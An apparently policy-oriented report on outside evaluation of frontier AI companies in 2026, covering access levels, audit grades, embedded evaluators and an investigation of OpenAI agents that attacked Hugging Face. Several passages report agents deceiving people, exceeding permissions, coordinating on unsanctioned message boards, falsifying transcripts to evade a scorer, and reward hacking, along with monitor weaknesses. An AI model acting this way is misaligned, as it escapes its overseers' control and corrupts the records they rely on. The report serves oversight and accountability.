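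Companies have reason to limit access, because token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator with deeper access might be able to reconstruct some of its weights. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators run their tools there. OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, has tested sealed computing environments that protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model by January 2026. The evidence for the value of white-box access came mostly from models whose weights anyone can download.

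With training records, evaluators could test claims that they can't check from the weights. For example, they could use logs of what the company rewarded to test a claim that it never trained the model to make its reasoning look good. But they couldn't be sure the logs were complete, because the company might have left out a training run, by mistake or on purpose. To rule that out, someone has to account for how the company used its chips and look for computing time that no recorded run explains.

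### Internal documents and staff

Internal documents let evaluators check claims about a company's conduct, such as whether it ran a required test before the release decision. They also let evaluators examine an argument in more detail than the company is willing to publish. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report this way. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, and METR published an original and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences. Reviewers working from documents can judge whether the evidence supports the argument, but they usually have to trust the underlying measurements.

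Documents describe what people were supposed to do. By interviewing staff from several departments separately, evaluators can test whether decisions followed the written procedure. Interviews won't reveal anything that none of the interviewees know, and they are weak protection against a group that has agreed to hide something.

### Three levels of access and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It does not define the term in detail, but it mentions three standards that companies could meet. *Expanding External Access* matches a level of access to each standard.

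| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including checkpoints and versions without safeguards, and read its reasoning | Subjects covered in training, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see token probabilities | Also tool settings and a full description of how the company ran its tests | State of the art |
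| AL3 | Also examine and alter its internals | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More innovative |

AL1 would suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk, and AL2 would suit a model with a large jump in ability. AL3 is for cases where the company will use the outside result to help decide whether to deploy the model. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3.

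This matching is an interpretation, as the paper acknowledges, and the European Commission or a company could read the Code differently. The paper's survey of practice also relied on public information, so it may have missed access that companies granted.

Many evaluators got less than even the lowest level of access. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the Code treats four working weeks as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious problems. They can't do much about a test that breaks or design a new one for behaviour that surprises them, and they may not have time to read extra documents the company sends. A longer period has a drawback besides delay, because the company may keep training the model during the evaluation and then release something noticeably different.

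### Auditing a company instead of a model

Access to a model can support only conclusions about that model. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader review called frontier AI auditing. Independent experts with deep and secure access to non-public information would verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Besides models, they would examine how the company allocates and protects its chips, who makes safety decisions, and how it responds to incidents.

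The proposal is based on the observation that a test can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An evaluator might assess a model correctly in March, and the company might then give it a new tool or relax a filter in April. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may contribute to harm when software links it to other tools and lets it work for hours. A company can also protect its public service well but leave the weights exposed on an internal system, where a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards.

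An auditor of the whole company would look for these problems. The auditor's confidence would depend on the depth of the audit, which the proposal grades in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL describes how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions, whereas the access levels above describe what evaluators receive to test one model.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss |
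|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | No evidence in a three-week test that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment |
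| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the auditors' monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-4, they no longer make that assumption, and they borrow methods used to verify arms control treaties, such as unannounced inspections and separate teams that share no equipment. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might eventually need this level.

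They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments started soon. The costs are loose estimates, and several contributors work for organisations that would probably carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. But even $1 million is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model.

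The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, had described a more limited role for outsiders five months earlier in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In its account, developers bring in assessors "where appropriate", at a time and depth that suit the model and its risks. Assessors can confirm the company's own tests by repeating or reviewing them, test its conclusions with different methods, or supply expertise that it lacks. The company gives them only the information they need, and their work complements its internal processes rather than replacing them.

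Few organisations can evaluate models well, so it makes sense to send them first to models that are close to a dangerous threshold. But the company's own tests determine whether a model looks close to one. If those tests are wrong, the company may see no reason to bring in outside evaluators.

The two accounts also differ on what should happen when a company refuses a request. Under the auditing proposal, an auditor would count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. A company that decides for itself when assessment is appropriate can choose not to arrange one, and outsiders may never learn that there was anything to assess.

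The Forum considered open-ended outside testing most valuable for models a company had deployed or was about to deploy. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An audit of the whole company could have included that model.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the closest anyone has come to assessing several companies together. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start what it calls a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps operating without anyone at the company authorising it or knowing about it. The assessment was not tied to the release of any model.

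Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information METR could disclose in its public report.

METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed means using benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it about their own use of agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that completed software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

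In assessing agents' motives, METR gave little weight to artificial tests of misbehaviour and concentrated on what agents had actually done. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR learned of some of these incidents from its own tests and public documents, but depended on the companies to notice and report the rest. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

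The evidence on opportunity shows most clearly what non-public information can add. To learn whether people could catch a misbehaving agent by reading its reasoning, METR used details of the models' design to establish that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have had to infer this from the models' behaviour. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, which METR had to take largely on trust. The monitors that read the reasoning varied in quality. In an early embedded exercise, a METR researcher tested monitors from inside Anthropic and found weaknesses, though monitoring would probably have caught current models planning to exploit them if it also covered the models' notes.

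METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

Readers can't use the report to compare the companies, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons. If one company's monitoring was much worse than the others', that company probably learned this from its private report, but its customers did not. Redactions also removed some interesting supporting details, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where it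 had noted otherwise.

The report appeared in May, two months after the assessment window closed. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Periodic assessments like these are better for detecting misalignment than a single test at release, because agents can cause harm inside a company long before the public can use them. But between assessments, the companies' own staff have to notice any problems.

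### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. On 29 July, eight days after disclosing the attack, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

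The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators did not examine either. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope.

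#### What the investigators saw and found

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set can show how agents carried out the attack, but it may leave out agents that knew about it and did something else. The investigators noted these gaps in their early drafts. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set, so the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning in total, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

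OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. In July, the news site The Decoder, reporting OpenAI's account, had written that they broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. But most of them had already worked out how to produce the required answers. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they were trying to get around that check, which OpenAI had not in fact set up. An outsider with access to the finished models but not the transcripts would have had little chance of discovering this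 motive.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would collect information for the group. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications the investigators found were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents' target was usually the scorer and that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

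The benchmark contributed to the trouble. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat. This explains how the trouble started, but not why so many agents continued once they were attacking a real company.

#### What they could not settle

The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it ruled out experiments like those in which Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript and observed what the model did next. The investigators could report the reasons that agents wrote down, but could not test whether a different instruction or a clear warning would have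 stopped them.

The records may also be incomplete. OpenAI collected the messages on 20 July, and by the day before, agents had enough control over the system storing them that they could feasibly have deleted or edited them. The investigators thought this was unlikely but could not rule it out. To check the coverage of the transcripts, they sampled 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their dataset included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if they had traced all 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages written by missing agents would be about 3%, or roughly 1,900 of the 63,000 messages that were not files.

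A larger doubt arises because the investigators delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did so because three people had six days for 1,300 transcripts, many of which were several million tokens long. A person would take around 50 hours to read one million tokens of ordinary English (about 750,000 words). The copies made mistakes that took a long time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One copy's description of an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

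The investigators could have repeated some of the analysis with another company's model, but OpenAI would then have had to send very sensitive transcripts to a competitor. The main findings don't depend on Sol's judgement alone, since the messages exist and the investigators read some of the key passages themselves. The estimates of how many agents had a given motive are less reliable.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the public report, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The private report contained more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others there. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They took no payment except free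 use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August, the same day as the independent firms' reports. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims, so nobody outside the company had verified its account of what it had fixed.

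A day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, including into whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. The seven questions that OpenAI agreed to included none of these three.

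## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack arrived at OpenAI's offices after the attack was over and had six days there to work through an agreed list of questions. In September 2026, AI companies promised a longer-lasting arrangement, in which staff from an outside organisation, usually called embedded evaluators, would work inside the company while it trained and used its models.

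### Why evaluators asked to come inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 29 September 2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by starting a rogue deployment or corrupting the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm, which prompting the finished model cannot reveal. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Evaluators inside the company can partly avoid this problem by reading what the model did in its ordinary work.

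Apollo argued that final-checkpoint tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. This is hard to dispute, since most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have caught it, because OpenAI's own researchers had employee-level access and still took months to notice the agents' behaviour. The one advantage outsiders would have had is that OpenAI's managers could not have reassigned them to a delayed launch.

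*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) on 21 September, recommends that companies begin such assessments with three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns.

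The companies worried mainly about secrets. Anthropic said that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be hacked. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

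GovAI argues that embedding evaluators helps with security, because they see sensitive material under stronger controls than they would elsewhere. Those controls protect files better than ideas, since an evaluator who learns why a training method works will still know it after leaving. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes two precautions under discussion in the autumn: having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. The first would probably make employees less candid. The second is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would leave AI companies short of evaluators, because so few organisations are qualified. It would affect METR, for example, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

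### The pledges of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint standards body. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Amodei pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI the same day. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as describing this as "employee-like access" to internal company systems. Amodei also wanted evaluators to be free to publish their key conclusions unedited, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days, according to Stan.

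These promises went far beyond earlier practice. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it published classed both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An evaluator under such a contract would have needed OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to leave out.

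"Employee-level" is a vague standard because employees of the same company can have very different access. A researcher might be able to read most of the code and internal chat but not board papers. Within a week of the pledges, outsiders tried to make the offer more definite. Their letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set conditions for embedding evaluators in the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

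OpenAI published its own priorities and principles on 22 September, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote the document. Ahmad defined a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and can be tested with evidence, and wrote that whoever makes the claim should also explain which risks and circumstances it applies to, what it assumes and when it no longer holds.

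Under these principles, several assessors would divide up the company's safety cases according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the case, and whether training methods reward deception or getting around restrictions. OpenAI also wanted assessors to attack its safeguards with grey-box access, and to test under realistic conditions how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes. The list is ambitious, and assessors could not do most of this work from outside the company.

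The principles also give a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes, and allow it to request redactions. A delay makes sense if the assessor finds a flaw in a monitor that an attacker or a model could exploit, but less sense if the finding is that staff broke a rule six months ago, because there is no flaw left to fix before publication.

Negotiating the contracts themselves was harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said this was still true on 5 October, though one thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve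 reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, usually removed only secret details, and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It was also working with SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

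Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic allows independent researchers to look under the hood*, a Ukrainian news report, that METR's team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't choose or remove, METR works in Anthropic's offices by invitation.

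OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in detail. The table compares these terms with Apollo's and with METR's at Anthropic.

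| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has screened and approved |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems open to them | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
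| Who sets the scope | METR decides on its methods | Both agreed on four claims; OpenAI selects the material | Both agreed on the subject; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Payment | Anthropic's standard for evaluators excludes equity and financial dependence | OpenAI's practice in 2025 was to offer payment, which some evaluators declined | None; OpenAI covers compute, equipment and workspace |
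| Redaction | Only within narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request it for confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Employee interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else | Not among the announced terms |
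| Appeal | METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified | OpenAI's dispute procedure for the pilots | OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |
| Publication | METR's own assessments, without an Anthropic veto | Two public reports | A public report on released models only; the full version goes to the board committee |

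METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the September pledges, but they give METR access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, so METR won't see anything those teams can't. The promise not to veto METR's publications may not extend to every outside evaluator, given what Anthropic told Reuters about new firms.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Its task is to review the tests that OpenAI uses after training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It will work with at least one internal-only model, but can't publish any results about such models. If a review on these terms had included OpenAI's main research model from the Hugging Face attack, the public would have learned nothing about it from Transluce. The board committee would have received the findings, but its proceedings are confidential.

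Other terms of the pilot between Transluce and OpenAI are better. Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

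METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits and can sample the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The two have also tentatively agreed on a new assessment of OpenAI's monitors. METR had already helped test the company's internal monitoring in 2026 and found weaknesses.

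Of the four arrangements, Goodfire's is the least like an independent check. Its researchers will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this closely resembles contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI may well learn more from Goodfire than from the other three, but their work deserves more weight as evidence of whether OpenAI's models are safe.

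### What Apollo may publish about an unfavourable finding

The rules on interviews and redaction matter most when a finding is bad for the company. Suppose Apollo interviews an approved engineer about a reinforcement learning run. The engineer says that a faulty grader gave the model full marks when it hid a failed step, and that staff knew about this for two weeks before anyone fixed it. Apollo then samples 10,000 attempts from the run's confidential logs and finds that 3% of them earned full marks this way.

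Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI confirms the engineer's account, Apollo can report both parts. OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove the 3% figure and the description of the grader on the grounds that they are confidential. Readers would then get the conclusion without much of the evidence, and Apollo could explain how the redaction affects their ability to judge it.

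If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo has to treat the two parts separately. The logs are enough to establish that training rewarded concealment, so Apollo can still report that, subject to redaction. But they don't show what staff knew. To report that, Apollo would need another dated record, such as a bug report or a message between engineers. The obvious place to look is Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, but Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read it. If OpenAI had not included the logs in the material it selected for Apollo, Apollo would have no independent evidence for the first part either.

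OpenAI is not allowed to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but this rule will be hard to enforce. The details of how a company grades its models are commercially valuable, and they will also usually contain the evidence of bad training incentives. A company could therefore honestly cite confidentiality and still remove the most damaging page of a report.

Apollo's right to explain all this publicly is called meta-transparency. In the example, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions about training incentives, but it could not reveal what the engineer had said. Without this right, the report would not mention what staff knew, and most readers would assume there was nothing to mention.

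How much readers should infer from a refusal depends on how often the company refuses for innocent reasons. The engineer might have been wrong, or the statement might have given away a real trade secret. Suppose that a reader starts with a 20% suspicion of a serious problem, and that OpenAI would decline to attest 60% of the time if there was a problem and 30% of the time if there was not. After a refusal, the probability of a problem is

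(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 33%.

That is a reason to ask more questions, but far from proof. If OpenAI declined 60% of the time in both cases, the probability would stay at 20% and the reader would learn nothing from the refusal. Meta-transparency is therefore most useful with a company that rarely refuses, and a company that wanted to weaken it could refuse routinely.

METR could probably say more about the same finding at Anthropic. Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, among other things, but none of these categories obviously covers a faulty grader. METR can also say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not disclose the redacted information. Learning that the company had no good reason to remove something is more useful to a reader than learning only that it is missing.

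### METR's first reports from Anthropic

On 5 November METR published two reports based on extensive non-public information from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This is the kind of disagreement that outside evaluation should make public, since it concerns the company's own threshold and relies on evidence few outsiders could see.

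The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the content.

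Meta-transparency is working as intended here, because readers know that most of the best evidence is missing, but they still can't check METR's reasoning from what remains. Checking matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both significantly uncertain about it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the October arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

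Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November reports, although the redaction categories it had announced three weeks earlier were much narrower. Work on the reports may have started under older terms, so METR's next reports will be a better test of whether the narrower categories make a difference.

### Critics and the "first phase"

Von Arx's main complaint about OpenAI's programme was that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. An evaluator who reads only the documents on a list will struggle to discover that the list is incomplete.

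Because Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to unapproved staff, an engineer also can't report a problem through Apollo without the company learning of the contact. Staff may be especially cautious now, since three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October warned in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

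OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for providing official statements about what they learn informally. Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI's announcement describes a first phase focused on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

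This defence has some merit. The new terms are clearly better than those of 2025, when evaluators could not publish without OpenAI's approval, and it is sensible to test security rules on a small scale before opening more systems. But Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning that promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, calling the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from the stronger commitment. The pilots also fall short of GovAI's recommendations, because six weeks or four months is not continuous assessment. If a problem appears after the evaluators leave, finding it will again be up to OpenAI's own staff.

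Apollo had reservations from the beginning. It called the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

The disagreement became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision during the discussions. In a memo, Nightingale judged that the access on offer was not enough to assess the claims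 in Apollo's scope.

If Meinke's description is right, Nightingale's conclusion follows fairly directly. Apollo is supposed to assess four claims about subversion. Records from one part of one model's training could support only the claim that training did not reward subversion, and only for that part. They would reveal almost nothing about internal use. Chen's word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to provide more later, but Apollo has only four months, and any negotiating would take time away from the assessment.

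OpenAI had promised "selected" models, checkpoints and other material, so it can argue that it never committed to a particular amount. Apollo could at least complain in public, which an evaluator under the 2025 contract terms might not have been free to do. Chen's reply suggests that complaining publicly can strain the relationship an evaluator depends on for access. The two sides were still negotiating on 5 December.

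## Who pays and staffs outside evaluation, and how it stays independent

Apollo's dispute with OpenAI was about access, which only the company can grant. Evaluators also need money, computing power and people who understand frontier models. AI companies have plenty of each, and an evaluator that gets any of them from the company it assesses could lose that support by publishing a damaging report.

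### A few small organisations

Small nonprofits such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce do much of the best-known outside work on frontier models, and each covers part of the problem. Commercial firms such as Gray Swan and Goodfire offer more specialised services. Government institutes also test models. Big consultancies have only recently begun working inside frontier companies.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) reports that METR has about 35 employees, and METR's website names 25 technical staff. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI alone has almost six times as many people working on safety as METR has employees.

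In 2026 METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, studied agents at four companies, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face and placed six people inside Anthropic. One staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic went through four versions of Mythos. If METR also placed teams of six at OpenAI, Google and Meta, the four teams would need 24 people, leaving almost none of its technical staff to develop new tests or investigate incidents.

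METR has found holes in Anthropic's monitoring and publicly disagreed with the company about a risk threshold, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is too small to record what Anthropic is doing, let alone act as a check on it. But six people can't watch everything a company with thousands of employees does. METR used to describe its role much more modestly. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight, and asked for help supporting governments and other auditors who would use its methods.

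### Hiring from the same pool

Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* why it is expensive for evaluators to grow. AI companies' arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model and developed its safeguards. To judge these arguments, METR needs people who could otherwise work at the companies, so it has to compete with them on pay, even though, as a nonprofit, it can't offer shares.

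One new organisation's budget gives an idea of the cost. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, which former OpenAI staff founded to set standards for AI audits. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 employees over two years. The full $13 million would be about $460,000 per employee per year, although it has to cover more than salaries.

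Staff also move between companies, evaluators and funders. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for Redwood Research, now appears on METR's staff list. Former insiders are useful because they know which records a company keeps and where problems are usually overlooked. But they may still own shares in their old employer, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a company one day has a reason not to annoy it.

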